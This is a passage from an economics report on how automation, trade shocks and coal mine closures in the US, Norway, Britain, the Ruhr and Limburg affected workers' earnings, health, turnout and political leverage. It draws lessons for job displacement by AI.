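Between 2000 and 2007, more people in exposed areas applied for disability benefits, but most of the extra applicants did not qualify, so the number of recipients did not increase. Robots account for 12 percent of the rise in applications for disability insurance over this period, and 22 percent of the rise for Supplemental Security Income, a program for disabled and older people with little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo found greater use of disability benefits over the longer period from 1990 to 2007, so the evidence is mixed.

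#### Routine occupations in Norway

Deaths follow a similar pattern in Norway, despite its much stronger safety net. *Technology-induced job loss risk, disability and all-cause mortality in Norway* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Skirbekk, 2021) followed nearly 800,000 people aged 33 to 52 who were employed in 2003. It scored each person's occupation by how routine its tasks were, since routine work is easier to automate or move abroad. The score covers office as well as manual work, which makes the study more relevant to AI than most research on robots.

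Men whose occupations scored one standard deviation above the average were 6.7 percent more likely to have died by 2019, after adjusting for age, education and family circumstances. For women, the figure was 5.5 percent. Both groups were also less likely to be employed and more likely to receive a disability pension.

People in routine jobs may already have had worse health, so Bratsberg and colleagues also compared brothers with brothers and sisters with sisters. The estimated effects on deaths were about the same size, although the one for sisters was too imprecise to rule out zero. Comparing siblings removes differences between families, but a man may still have a more routine job than his brother because of poor health. Routine work could also be harmful in itself. The study therefore does not show that automation caused these deaths, and it cannot show how many more there would have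 been with less public support.

### Turnout in areas with more robots

The best evidence that automation discourages voting comes from *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023). The study compares changes in the number of votes cast in American counties from 2000 to 2008 and from 2008 to 2016, using the standard measures of exposure to robots and Chinese imports. The table gives the estimated effects of a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure, which for robots is about half a robot per 1,000 workers.

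| Outcome | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Annual household income per adult | −$571 | −$762 |
| Growth in presidential votes over eight years | −1.0 points | +0.6 points (not significant) |
| Growth in votes for the House of Representatives over eight years | −1.3 points | +1.8 points (weakly significant) |

The two shocks reduced incomes by similar amounts, but only robots reduced voting. The difference between their effects on presidential votes is statistically significant. The decline in voting is therefore hard to explain by lower income alone.

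The one-point effect is on the growth in votes, which averaged 7.9 percent over eight years. Turnout itself fell by only about half a point, which implies that a full robot per 1,000 workers would lower it by about one point. Chugunova and colleagues calculate that each robot reduced the number of votes cast by about 13, or around 1 million nationwide for the 80,000 robots added in a typical eight-year period. Like other national totals based on local comparisons, this one depends on the assumption that robots had no effect on voting in areas without them.

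Each robot eliminated six jobs locally. If the estimate of thirteen lost votes per robot is right, many of the people who stopped voting had not lost a job to a robot.

Chugunova and colleagues also studied individuals, using a national survey of Americans aged 18 to 65. People with one standard deviation more personal exposure to robots were 12 percentage points less likely to say they had voted in the last presidential election. To avoid using jobs that people had taken because of automation, the researchers predicted each person's occupation from age, sex, education, region and their father's background. This weakens the evidence, because many of these traits affect voting anyway, and adjusting for age, sex, education and income may not fully remove their influence. Living in an area with more robots made no difference after accounting for personal exposure, which fits poorly with the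 county results.

#### Beliefs about what government can do

To find out why the two shocks had different effects, Chugunova and colleagues ran an online experiment with 835 Americans in early 2021. Each person read a mock newspaper article about layoffs at a factory. The cause of the layoffs was new technology for one group, foreign competition (mainly from China) for another, and a reorganization by management for a third.

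Readers thought the layoffs would be equally damaging whatever the cause, but 49.5 percent of the automation group called them inevitable, compared with 30.3 percent of the trade group. Only 6 percent of the automation group thought the federal government could have prevented them, compared with 21 percent of the trade group.

Chugunova and colleagues connect these beliefs to turnout through a simple model of the decision to vote:

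U = B × P + D − c

The value of voting (U) depends on how much better off the voter would be if their preferred candidate won (B), the chance that one vote decides the election (P), the satisfaction of voting (D) and the effort it takes (c). People who think that no government can stop automation expect less from any candidate, so B is smaller and they have less reason to vote.

The researchers simplify the model to B + D, arguing that P is tiny and c is the same for both shocks. But B is multiplied by P, so if P is tiny, B hardly matters. A $10,000 benefit multiplied by a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election is worth one cent. The explanation works better if people overestimate that chance, or if they find voting less satisfying when they think politicians are helpless.

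The experiment also did not show that reading about automation made anyone less willing to vote. People in all three groups strongly agreed that voting was important. Only 9 percent of the automation group wanted the government to do nothing, and that group was more likely than the trade group to say that politicians paid the issue too little attention. The participants were also younger and more often male than the general population. The results are good evidence that people see automation as harder to prevent, but only suggestive evidence that this keeps them from voting.

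#### Fewer campaign advertisements

Presidential campaigns ran fewer and cheaper television advertisements in areas more exposed to robots, but not in areas more exposed to Chinese imports. Advertisements in robot-exposed areas were more likely to link jobs to trade, and less likely to discuss Social Security or to discuss jobs without mentioning trade. Politicians may have preferred to blame foreign competition, but the data had no category for automation, so it is hard to know how often campaigns mentioned it.

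Campaigns may have advertised less because they expected fewer people to vote, or the reduced advertising may have led fewer people to vote. The drop in votes remained after Chugunova and colleagues adjusted for advertising spending, so advertising is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

#### How strong the evidence is

The county comparison is the most convincing part of the study. It accounts for migration, changes in education, swing states and earlier trends in voting. But it covers only three presidential elections and depends heavily on car-making regions, so anything else that discouraged voters there in 2008 or 2016 could have affected the result. Research on layoffs generally has found small or mixed effects on turnout. Robots probably reduced voting somewhat, but the evidence does not show that automation always would, and the reason is uncertain.

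If the effect is real, it could make automation worse for displaced workers. Chugunova and colleagues point out that politicians who hear mainly from voters worried about trade may restrict imports, which gives firms more reason to replace workers with machines at home. The 2018 and 2019 tariffs partly fit this concern, because protected industries spent more on equipment but hardly any more on wages.

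Chugunova and colleagues also question how much influence workers had over trade policy. Members of Congress from areas exposed to Chinese imports voted for more protection, but factory owners wanted protection too, so it is unclear which group the politicians were responding to. Owners usually gain from automation, so displaced workers would have to win help without the owners' support.

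## Coal mine closures in Britain and the United States

British coal miners once had more leverage over their government than almost any other group of workers. Their strikes in 1972 and 1974 won large pay raises, and the second led to an election that removed the prime minister. In 1985 they ended a year-long strike without winning any concessions, and within ten years most of their jobs were gone. American coal mining collapsed after 2011, as power companies switched to cheaper natural gas.

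### How the miners won in 1972 and 1974

The British miners' strength in 1972 came from power stations' heavy reliance on coal and from the fact that nearly all the men who dug it belonged to one union, the National Union of Mineworkers. Phillips (2006), in *The 1972 Miners' Strike*, reports that the workforce of the National Coal Board, the state company that ran the mines, had nevertheless fallen from 517,000 in 1963–64 to 281,500 in 1971–72. Coal's share of British energy had dropped from 73.7 percent to 46.6 percent during the 1960s.

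The union wanted raises of 35 to 47 percent, while the government hoped to settle for about 7 percent. When the strike began in January, ministers expected little disruption because most of the power stations' coal was already on site. They underestimated the pickets, who stopped coal from moving between sites and tried to keep out the oil that power stations needed to start their boilers. Train drivers and unionized truck drivers supported them. Taylor stresses in *National Coal Strike 1972* that a shrinking union could still cause massive disruption by stopping the movement of coal.

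A month into the strike, the government declared a state of emergency to ration electricity. It then asked a judge, Lord Wilberforce, to review the miners' pay claim. He recommended a raise of about 20 percent, including a special increase to bring miners' wages closer to those of other workers. The union held out for more and got it within a day, which raised the annual cost of the settlement from £85 million to about £116 million.

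The miners had even more bargaining power in the winter of 1973–74 because the price of oil, coal's main rival, had just soared. They refused to work overtime and then went on strike. Prime Minister Edward Heath limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week, called an election on the question of who governed Britain, and lost.

A simple formula shows why these strikes worked:

T = S / (B − R)

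T is the number of weeks that power stations can keep running, S is their fuel stock, B is the fuel they burn each week, and R is the fuel that reaches them each week during the strike. In an invented example, power stations have 15 million tons of coal and burn 1.5 million tons a week. With no deliveries, they run out after 10 weeks. If working mines, imports and oil together replace 1 million tons a week, the stations can run for 30 weeks, or 60 with twice the stock. If R is as large as B, they never run out.

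An overtime ban reduces coal stocks before the strike begins, and pickets reduce new deliveries. The miners could win if they could manage without wages for longer than the stocks lasted, as they could in 1972.

### How the government prepared for another strike

The miners' success gave politicians a strong reason to find replacements for the miners' work. On February 28, 1972, as the strike was ending, a Member of Parliament said that the picketing of power stations had revealed a weakness in national security, and asked about larger reserves of fuel (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1972). Two weeks later, another member asked how the government would make power stations less dependent on coal. The minister answered that the matter needed further study (Hansard, 1972).

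*A War of Position?* (Vinen, 2019) uses government documents released since 2010 to challenge the common belief that Margaret Thatcher became prime minister in 1979 with a plan to defeat the miners. People who believe this often cite the Ridley report, a 1977 Conservative report that discussed using trucks instead of trains and a more centralized police force. Vinen found little evidence that ministers went back to the report once they were in power. The report had also suggested buying off powerful groups of workers and picking a fight in an industry where the government could win, and nobody thought coal was such an industry.

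The government backed down in its first confrontation with the miners. In February 1981, someone leaked a list of pits that the Coal Board wanted to close, and some miners walked out. The government dropped the closures within a week because coal stocks would not have lasted long in a national strike.

Officials then set up a committee to plan for a strike. They built up coal stocks, at first mainly to deter the miners from striking. Even in January 1982, the energy secretary, Nigel Lawson, wrote to Thatcher that there was very little prospect of "inflicting total defeat" on the union. Ministers also wanted more nuclear power, partly to reduce the miners' hold over electricity, but no new reactor was ready before the next strike ended. Converting coal-fired power stations to burn oil was quicker, and Jones reports in *Cabinet records reveal how news media was misled over power cut threat*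 that by March 1983 Thatcher had heard that this secret work was well advanced.

### Why the strike of 1984–85 failed

The next national strike began in March 1984, after the Coal Board announced more closures. This time coal stocks were high, and demand for electricity was about to fall for the summer. Most miners in Nottinghamshire, one of the most productive coalfields, kept working, in part because the union had not held a national vote on the strike. Power stations burned much more oil, and imports replaced some of the missing coal. In *Elaborate subterfuge in power stations kept lights on during miners strike*, Jones reports that the head of the electricity generating board promised Thatcher during the strike that supplies would last until June 1985. The miners went back to work in March 1985 without causing the power cuts that had won them the earlier strikes.

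The miners' demand in 1984 was also harder to win than their demand in 1972, when they wanted higher pay for producing coal that the country needed. They now wanted to keep open pits that were losing money, so refusing to work in those pits did the Coal Board little harm. The strike could succeed only if it also stopped coal from the profitable pits, and many miners at those pits did not join it.

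Some people attribute the defeat to law, policing and divisions among the miners rather than to fuel. New laws had made it harder for unions to take effective action, and the police arrested more than 11,000 people during the strike. Policing could make a difference. In 1972, about 400 officers kept open the road to Longannet, a large Scottish power station, against some 2,000 pickets. But this took a tenth of Scotland's police resources, and the police could not have done the same everywhere.

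The retreat of 1981 is evidence that fuel mattered a great deal, because Thatcher was already in power and still gave way when stocks were low. Vinen notes that her cabinet was also bitterly divided over the budget at the time, so fuel may not have been the only reason.

The effect of divisions among miners is hard to separate from the effect of fuel supply, because the men who worked during the strike also kept coal moving to the power stations. The government had not planned for this split. An internal review in 1981 concluded that only a rival union could divide the miners and that there was no serious possibility of one, but one formed in 1985, mainly in Nottinghamshire. Large coal stocks probably saved the government from an early defeat, but it might still have lost if every miner had joined the strike.

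Both explanations depend on whether someone or something else could do the strikers' work. Coal stocks eventually run out, and working miners can change their minds, but AI that could do all the strikers' work would make R equal to B for as long as it ran. A strike would then have little force, even if the workers were united and the law was on their side.

### What displaced miners lost

Britain had about 250,000 coal miners in 1975 and fewer than 50,000 by 1995, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *The Cost of Climate Change Policy*. A third of the country's coal mines closed in 1985 and 1986 alone. To measure the cost to the miners, Rud and colleagues followed the 2,152 displaced workers in their sample for 15 years and compared them with similar factory workers. They added up the losses like this:

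Total loss = Σₖ dₖ / 1.05ᵏ⁻¹, for k = 1 to 15

Here dₖ is the share of former annual earnings that a miner lost in year k after displacement. Dividing by 1.05 for each year that passes gives less weight to later losses, so a pound lost in the fifteenth year counts about half as much as one lost in the first.

| Measure | Loss after 1 year | Loss after 15 years | Total loss, in years of former earnings |
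|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of miners who had a job | 40% | 20% | 3.9 |
| Earnings of miners who returned to work within four years | 80% | 10–20% | 4.0 |
| Earnings of all displaced miners | 90% | 30% | 6.0 |

The highest total equals about £100,000 in 2000 prices. It may be somewhat too high, because Rud and colleagues counted anyone missing from the payroll data as earning nothing, and the data do not cover self-employed people. But even the lowest total is more than twice the 20-year total in an American study of mass layoffs, which was 1.7 years of earnings.

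Lower pay accounted for about two-thirds of the largest estimate of lost earnings, and lack of work for the other third. Helping miners find any job would therefore have prevented only part of the loss. Rud and colleagues could not tell why the new jobs paid so much less. Mining skills may have been of little use elsewhere, and miners may have been unable or unwilling to move. Their old wages had also reflected a strong union and the dangers of working underground. If part of a miner's pay compensated for that danger, his overall loss was smaller than his lost earnings.

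Mine closures also hurt people who had never been miners. Economics Observatory's *How has deindustrialisation affected living standards in the UK?* cites research showing that men who lost jobs in the pits took factory jobs that women would otherwise have held. The government paid for retraining, new infrastructure and support for small businesses, but these had limited success.

### Children who grew up during the closures

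The closures also affected the next generation. *The Persistent Human Costs of Deindustrialization* (Brey and Rueda, 2024) uses two surveys that have followed everyone born in Britain during one week of 1958 and one week of 1970. It compares people from counties that had many pit closures per resident with people from counties that had fewer. The children's health at birth was unrelated to later closures. Brey and Rueda also checked their results using the age of the pits, since older pits tended to close first.

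Children in the more exposed counties were shorter. Part of the gap closed as they got older, but they were still about 0.3 centimeters shorter as adults. By then they were also more likely to have diabetes, back pain, cancer or depression. They were less likely to own a home and more likely to receive benefits, and the women tended to earn less.

The difference of 0.3 centimeters is small, but it is an average for whole counties, where many children had no parent in mining, so the effect on miners' children could have been much larger. Brey and Rueda found that parents in the exposed counties had worse jobs, took more sick leave and relied more on benefits. Their families also lived in worse housing and spent less on leisure. Childhood poverty is therefore a likely cause of the later health problems, although the study does not prove it.

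People who grew up with more mine closures also had children earlier, often as teenagers, and their babies were more likely to have a health problem at birth. But men from the exposed counties stayed in education longer, and the loss of well-paid mining jobs may have given boys less reason to leave school early. The extra schooling did not make up for their other disadvantages.

Moving away helped only partly. People exposed to closures in childhood were no more likely than others to move later in life, and perhaps less likely. Those who did move tended to have better-educated parents or weaker local ties, but they still did worse than people who had grown up with fewer closures.

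Much of this harm came from closures before the 1984 strike. British mining employed more than 700,000 people in the late 1950s and half as many a decade later. The older group in the study grew up during those closures. Unemployment in Britain did not reach a million until January 1972, so a healthy national job market was not enough to protect these children.

### Votes in the former coalfields

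The coalfields had been strongholds of the Labour Party, which grew out of the unions, but many have since turned to other parties. Research cited by Economics Observatory found that the places that had suffered most from government spending cuts were more likely to vote to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum. Most of these places were former industrial centers with little local tax revenue and many people on benefits. The finding covers industrial areas in general, so it does not show that pit closures changed anyone's vote.

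In 2019, the Conservatives won Bolsover, a mining seat in Derbyshire that the former miner Dennis Skinner had held for Labour since 1970. Labour won it back in 2024. In the same election, nearby Ashfield elected Lee Anderson, a former miner standing for the right-wing party Reform UK. Reform won control of the county councils in Durham and Nottinghamshire in May 2025. That October, in an election for the Welsh parliament, voters in Caerphilly, in the South Wales coalfield, chose Plaid Cymru, a left-of-center party that wants Welsh independence, over both Labour and Reform.

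These results show that Labour can no longer count on the coalfields, though they do not point in one political direction. People there probably gain leverage from this, because several parties now have a reason to compete for their votes. The miners had a different kind of leverage in 1972, when they could put pressure on a government between elections. The voters have also changed, since a miner who was 30 when the strike ended turned 70 in 2025, and many of his neighbors are too young to have worked in a pit.

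### American coal workers after 2011

American coal companies employed about 99,000 people in 2011 and fewer than half as many ten years later. *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal* (Colmer, Krause and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the falling price of natural gas relative to coal caused 92 percent of the drop in coal production between 2008 and 2016, and environmental rules another 6 percent. A strike could have done little to stop this decline, because power companies already had a cheaper fuel.

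Colmer and colleagues used tax and census records to follow about 29,500 people who had worked full-time in coal every year from 2007 to 2011. They compared these workers with 123,000 other full-time workers, adjusting for age, sex, race, earlier earnings, workplace size and other differences. Seven percent of the coal workers had a college degree, compared with 38 percent of the others, but the coal workers earned more, an average of about $92,000 a year.

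The researchers found that coal workers lost an average of 1.6 years' pay from 2012 to 2019 relative to the comparison group, with a year's pay defined as each person's average annual earnings before the decline. Someone who had been earning $80,000 a year would lose that much by earning $48,000 a year for four of the eight years. The coal workers spent about a third of a year less in work and earned 17 percent less in the years when they had a job.

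This is much less than the British miners lost, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the American one covers eight years instead of fifteen and includes people who kept their jobs in coal. Pay also fell for those who stayed in the industry.

Coal workers with jobs outside mining still earned about 30 percent less than comparable workers who had also changed industry. The gap was 34 percent for those who had also moved to another area. People who move differ from people who stay, so this does not prove that moving was useless, but it does suggest that a shortage of local jobs explains only part of the earnings loss. Colmer and colleagues think a mismatch of skills mattered more. Hyman's study of Trade Adjustment Assistance found larger gains among people who moved, but those workers had access to retraining and had earned much less than coal workers to begin with.

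Mine closures also hurt the surrounding economy. Nason, Scavette and Stephens (2026), in *The Local Economic Impact of Coal Mine Closures*, report that more than half of the mines in Appalachia closed between 2011 and 2016. They estimate a job loss multiplier of 2.0, which would normally mean that one other local job disappeared for each mining job lost. This effect was larger than in earlier coal busts, probably because the gap between mining wages and other local wages had grown, so each lost mining job took more spending out of the area.

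### Disability benefits as unplanned support

In both countries, many former coal workers ended up on sickness or disability benefits. Rud and colleagues cite a study of people in England and Wales who were miners in 1981. Ten years later, only about 30 percent had a job, and around half said they were permanently sick or had retired early. Researchers call this "hidden unemployment" because official unemployment figures leave such people out.

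The term does not mean that these men were pretending to be ill. Mining damages health, and losing a job can make it worse. A miner with a bad back might have kept working in a well-paid job he knew, but had little chance of persuading a new employer to hire him. British benefits also gave people a reason to stay out of work, because they could pay more to the sick than to the unemployed, and claimants who tried to return to work risked losing money. In the 2021 census, the share of people with a severely limiting disability was almost twice as high in the former coalfields as in the south of England, after adjusting for age.

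American coal workers also turned to disability benefits, but these replaced very little of their lost income. Between 2012 and 2019, they spent an average of 0.37 more years receiving Social Security than the comparison group. Social Security also pays retirement pensions, so Colmer and colleagues repeated the analysis for people born in 1960 or later, who were too young to claim one. The increase for this group was 0.20 years, still more than the sample's average of 0.14 years.

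For the whole group, the extra Social Security income came to about 0.08 of a year's pay, or 5 percent of lost earnings. For a worker who had earned $92,000 a year, that would be roughly $7,000 in benefits against $147,000 in lost earnings. This figure may overstate the role of disability benefits, since it covers the whole household and could include a spouse's pension. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which is meant for workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade, was of little use to coal workers because coal's main competitor was American gas.

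Disability benefits are a poor substitute for planned support. They require people to show that they cannot work, which discourages them from looking for a job, and they give nothing to a healthy person whose skills have lost their value. British dockworkers were better protected when shipping containers eliminated much of their work from the 1960s, because their unions had negotiated long-lasting guarantees against layoffs. Research cited by Economics Observatory found that containers had no long-term effect on the dockworkers' employment, sick leave or death rates, even after the guarantees ended in 1989. The Ruhr and Dutch Limburg used guarantees to manage coal mine closures.

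## Planned mine closures in the Ruhr and Dutch Limburg

The Ruhr valley in western Germany and southern Limburg in the Netherlands both lost their entire coal industry. Governments, mining companies and unions negotiated the closures, and neither region had anything like the British strike of 1984–85. Miners fared much better than in Britain, but the agreements did less for their children and for people who worked outside the mines.

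### How the Ruhr closed its pits

In 1957, about 500,000 people worked in the Ruhr's 140 hard coal mines. By 2016 only about 4,500 were left, and the last mine closed in December 2018. Dahlbeck, Gärtner and colleagues (2022) trace the decline to cheap oil and imported coal in *Analysis of the historical structural change in the German hard coal mining*. Mechanization also removed many jobs. German miners each produced about 1.6 tons per shift in 1957 and 7.3 tons in 2015. At the 2015 rate, Germany could have mined its 1957 output with about 134,000 workers instead of 607,000. Some of that improvement came from closing the least productive pits, so machines alone would have saved less labor.

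Many companies originally owned the mines. In the late 1960s the federal government threatened to withdraw all its aid unless they merged. In 1969 the companies put 52 mines into one company, Ruhrkohle AG (now RAG), but kept their land, their housing and the more profitable parts of their businesses. The unions won a rule that every closure had to come with a social plan, an agreement on severance pay and other support.

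The merger made it much easier to avoid dismissals. When a pit closed, RAG could move the younger miners to another pit and offer the older ones early retirement. Politicians of all the main parties came to accept that no miner should become unemployed, and the industry avoided compulsory layoffs throughout its decline. Transfers could still be hard on miners, who sometimes had to move house or commute a long way and were often deeply attached to their old pit.

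Men who had worked underground for many years could stop working at 50 if there was no equivalent job for them. The state paid them an allowance until they were 55, when the pension system took over. Dahlbeck and colleagues report that mine employees lost little money by retiring early. But many people at the mines' suppliers, who had lost their jobs for the same reason, received little or no severance pay.

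Miners also had unusual control over their employer. Under a 1951 law, workers in large coal and steel companies have as many representatives as the shareholders on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The board cannot appoint or remove the personnel director if most of the workers' representatives object. *Socially acceptable restructuring of the Ruhr area* (Wodopia, 2019) describes this arrangement as an equal say over investment, staffing and closures. In practice, RAG had to settle what would happen to the workers before it closed a pit.

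### Why early retirement takes time

A promise like this depends heavily on how fast the mines close. Suppose a region has 45,000 miners, 1,000 of each age from 20 to 64, and the mines stop hiring. If everyone retires at 65, only 10,000 will retire over the next ten years. If the last pit closes then, the other 35,000 will need new jobs.

If miners can retire at 50, the 15,000 who are already that old can leave at once and another 10,000 will reach 50 within ten years, so 20,000 will need new jobs. The closure has to take thirty years for every miner to go straight from the pit into retirement.

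Germany's final closure agreement took a similar approach. In 2007, the federal government, the coal states, the union and RAG agreed to end subsidies in 2018. Underground workers who were at least 37 in 2007, and surface workers who were at least 42, were guaranteed a job and then financial support until they drew a pension. A miner aged 37 in 2007 would be 48 in 2018, nearly old enough to retire early. Miners who left under this scheme received 80 percent of their last take-home pay. In return, according to WRI's *Germany*, workers gave up wage increases and shared shifts to prevent layoffs.

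Closing the mines in 2018 instead of 2014 cost about €12 billion more, or about €375,000 for each of the roughly 32,000 miners Germany had left in 2007.

Early retirement may also be a wasteful way to help people who could still work. A study of workers in Germany's brown coal industry, which is still closing, recommends that the government subsidize moves to new jobs instead. PIK's *Coal phase-out could be cheaper than currently implemented in Germany* (2024) reports that the government has set aside €5 billion to let these workers retire at 58 on a full pension. But job subsidies only help if other employers are hiring, and few employers were hiring in the Ruhr in the 1980s.

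### How miners kept their leverage

By the 1990s, German coal cost about three times as much as imported coal. *Future Technology Hubs or Backwater?* (Janssen, Keller and colleagues, 2020) puts the peak of the subsidies at between €7 billion and €13 billion a year, depending on the measure. One of its lower figures, €7.5 billion for 1989, works out at more than €55,000 per miner. Much of the money came from outside the region. From 1974 to 1995, electricity customers across West Germany paid a surcharge known as the "coal penny."

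Dahlbeck and colleagues point to several sources of the miners' leverage, which did not come from the market value of their coal. The government wanted a domestic energy supply, especially after the oil crisis of 1973, and it feared unrest in the country's industrial center. Members of all parties in the state parliament formed a "coal group" in 1964 to defend the mines. The Social Democrats, who governed the state from 1966 to 2005, also took up the miners' cause.

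Votes, board seats and a strong union protected the miners for decades after their work stopped being profitable. This is one of the more hopeful findings for workers whose labor might lose its value because of AI.

But this protection weakened as the number of miners fell. Germany's constitutional court struck down the coal penny in 1994. In 1997 the miners' union merged with the chemical and leather workers' unions to make up for its lost influence, and it could no longer bring huge crowds to the capital. By 2005, the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats openly wanted to end the subsidies. The miners still got generous terms in 2007, probably in part because so few were left to pay for.

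### What happened to the rest of the Ruhr

The Ruhr fell behind the rest of the country even though its miners were well protected. The table uses figures from Dahlbeck and colleagues to compare the Ruhr with West Germany up to 1990 and with all of Germany after that.

| Measure | Ruhr | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total employment, 1964–1990 | −7% | +11% |
| Unemployment rate, 1987–88 | 15.1% | 8.4% |
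| People aged 15–65 in jobs with social insurance, 2015 | 50.9% | 56.9% |
| Disposable income per person, 1975 | €5,521 | €5,552 |
| Disposable income per person, 2014 | €19,395 | €21,117 |

Incomes in the Ruhr were about average in 1975 but 8 percent below average in 2014. This contradicts Regions Beyond Coal's *Just transition for regions and generations*, which presents the Ruhr as a success story and reports that its average income is on par with the rest of Germany's. The new service jobs mostly paid far less than mining had.

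A no-dismissal guarantee does not help young people who have never had a job. Those who would once have followed their fathers into the pits had to look elsewhere, and many left. *Regional Economic Impacts of the Just Energy Transition* (2026) notes that this gradually weakened the region's skills, while older workers left the labor force permanently. Between 1961 and 2015, the number of people under 20 fell by 43 percent in the Ruhr and by 25 percent in North Rhine-Westphalia as a whole.

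Mine closures also destroyed jobs in other industries. Janssen and colleagues studied closures from 1975 to 2017 and found that employment fell in steel, other manufacturing, construction and services. Employment in research and information technology grew faster after mines closed, but these jobs required very different skills, and some former mining areas gained far more of them than others.

The state's best long-term investment was probably in education. The Ruhr had no full university until Bochum's opened in 1965, and it now has 22 universities and colleges with about 260,000 students, though more than a quarter of them are enrolled at a distance-learning university and may live anywhere. The share of local workers with a degree rose from 3.9 percent in 1980 to 12 percent in 2015, still below the state average of 13.4 percent. Early results from Janssen and colleagues suggest that new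 technical colleges helped some mining areas move into research and technology.

Other policies held the region back. Much of the money meant to renew the economy went to coal and steel companies. Into the 1970s, the old mine owners also refused to sell land to other large employers, a practice locals called the "land lockout". Opel, which built a car factory in Bochum, was one of the few big companies to move in. The state did not set up a fund to buy and clean up old industrial sites until 1979, more than twenty years after the decline began.

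The damage was worst in the north of the Ruhr, where mining lasted longest. In 2016, unemployment was 14.7 percent in the northern city of Gelsenkirchen and 6.7 percent in the Ennepe-Ruhr district in the south. The south also got universities earlier, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the late closures.

#### Whether the guarantees prevented lasting harm

These figures don't show how the Ruhr would have done if its mines had closed quickly. Dahlbeck and colleagues think the Ruhr avoided much of the hardship of the British coalfields, which seems likely given how much British miners lost. But the comparison is informal, and the two countries differed in many other policies.

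*De-Industrialization, Local Joblessness and The Male-Female Employment Gap* (Fritzsche, 2024) uses census records from Belgium, France, Britain and West Germany to study mining's decline from 1960 to 2010. The share of men with a job fell further in the harder-hit regions and has not recovered. Women's employment rose enough to make up for this within about thirty years, although the population in those regions also grew more slowly. The study combines all four countries, so it cannot show whether men in the Ruhr did better than men in British mining towns.

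There is less evidence on how the closures affected miners' health. Generous pensions could not undo the damage from years of working underground, and that damage is hard to separate from any harm caused by losing the work.

The Social Democrats have also lost support in the Ruhr. In the federal election of February 2025, the far-right Alternative for Germany narrowly won the most party votes in Gelsenkirchen. It also did well in places that never had a mine, so the result is weak evidence of the closures' effect. But it suggests that protecting the miners did not win the Social Democrats lasting support in the region.

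### Limburg's ten-year closure

Limburg had much less time than the Ruhr. The Dutch government decided in 1965 to close all the region's mines, and the last ones stopped production in December 1974. Mining costs had risen, and the discovery of a huge gas field in the north of the country had given the Netherlands a cheaper fuel.

Joop den Uyl, the economics minister, promised work for every miner. The unions had demanded "no closure without new employment," which ECDPM's *Limburg's black gold, the move away from it* describes as a central part of the plan. The state owned the largest mines, which helped it manage the process, and it paid for miners to retrain.

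The Limburg mines closed faster than new jobs appeared. From 1965, they cut their workforce by about 6,000 men a year. *Vijf jaar mijnsluiting en de gevolgen voor het personeel de periode 1965-1970*, a review of the first five years, estimates that the cuts affected one in four workers in southern Limburg and one in two in the eastern mining area. Smeets, who headed Kerkrade, one of the largest mining towns, reported in *De oostelijke mijnstreek als sluitpost van de herstructurering* that by January 1970, 32,000 mining jobs had gone and industry had created 8,000 new ones, of which former miners had filled only 3,300.

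Some of the other miners retired, and others found jobs for themselves on the railways or in textile factories. But the government did not keep its promise to have new jobs ready before it closed the mines.

#### Chemicals and government offices

The state mining company, later called DSM, had been making fertilizer from coke-oven gas since around 1930, and it survived the closure of its mines by turning to chemicals and plastics. In the first five years it cut its coal workforce to a sixth of its former size, while the private mines still had almost half of theirs. The chemical plants probably helped it cut jobs faster, because it could offer some miners other work. But the plants could not take everyone, and miners at the private companies had no such plants to move to.

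In the 1970s, the government also moved the pension fund for public employees and part of the national statistics office from the area around The Hague to Heerlen, the main town of the eastern mining area. Offices like these are steadier employers than factories because they do not depend on local customers or the price of coal. But the jobs suited miners' well-educated children better than the miners, and some went to staff who moved with the offices. Moving offices would also be a weak response to advanced AI, which could do much of the clerical work.

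#### The results by 1978 and later

The government's aims shrank as the national economy slowed. Nijsten's *Evaluatie van het regionaal-economisch beleid in het herstructureringsgebied Zuid-Limburg na de mijnsluiting* contrasts the promise of 1965 with a plan from late 1978, which aimed only to stop unemployment from rising further before 1981. Youth unemployment peaked at 22 percent. Dutch disability benefits were generous and fairly easy to get at the time, so the unemployment figures probably missed many older men who had stopped working.

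Some towns still feel that the mine owners left without paying their share. Dutch News' *Former mining towns want compensation from private owners* (2025) reports that they have asked the families who owned the private mines for money. The Wendels, one of those families, replied that they had closed their mines with the greatest respect for their workers. Limburg's mining towns have also moved to the right. Geert Wilders's anti-immigration Party for Freedom came first in Heerlen and Kerkrade in the 2023 national election, though it also came first nationally.

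### What the agreements depended on

Both regions had strong unions and governments willing to spend heavily. The Ruhr did better at keeping its promise to miners mainly because it had more time. It also had dozens of pits close together under one employer, so a miner could often move to another pit and keep doing the same work.

A growing national economy also helped, especially for people the guarantees did not cover. German hard coal mining lost about 355,000 jobs between 1957 and 1970, well over half of all the jobs it would ever lose, and for most of that time other industries were short of workers. After 1973, RAG still avoided dismissing its miners, but unemployment in the Ruhr rose sharply because there was little other work. In Limburg, the last mines closed just as the boom was ending.

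These conditions would be hard to meet if AI displaced a large share of the workforce within a few years. In the example of the 45,000 miners, closing the mines over five years would leave 25,000 without work even if everyone could retire at 50. Support would also cost much more. West Germany could afford its coal subsidies in 1989 because it had only about 130,000 miners. Supporting three million workers, roughly a tenth of its workforce, just as generously would have cost more than €170 billion a year, with fewer people working to pay for it.

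## Eastern Germany and Russia after the end of communism

After 1989, eastern Germany and Russia replaced their entire economic systems within a few years, whereas the Ruhr and Limburg each lost one industry. Eastern Germany lost about a third of its jobs in three years, so it is probably the closest precedent for mass displacement in a modern economy. Russian companies kept most of their workers but often did not pay them, and the country's death rate rose by 40 percent.

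### How eastern Germany lost its industrial jobs

The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989. The following March, East Germans elected a government that favored rapid reunification, and on July 1, 1990, they adopted the West German mark. Their wages converted at one to one, although the eastern currency was worth far less in trade. Suppose a factory spent 4 eastern marks, mostly on wages, to make something that sold abroad for 1 western mark. It broke even at an exchange rate of four to one, but after the currency union it spent 4 western marks to earn 1.

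Eastern factories also lost customers because East Germans could now buy western goods and demand from other formerly communist countries slumped. *From Reunification to Economic Integration* (Burda and Hunt, 2001) reports that industrial production fell by two-thirds within 18 months of the Wall's opening. Between 1989 and 1992, total output fell by roughly 30 percent and employment by 35 percent.

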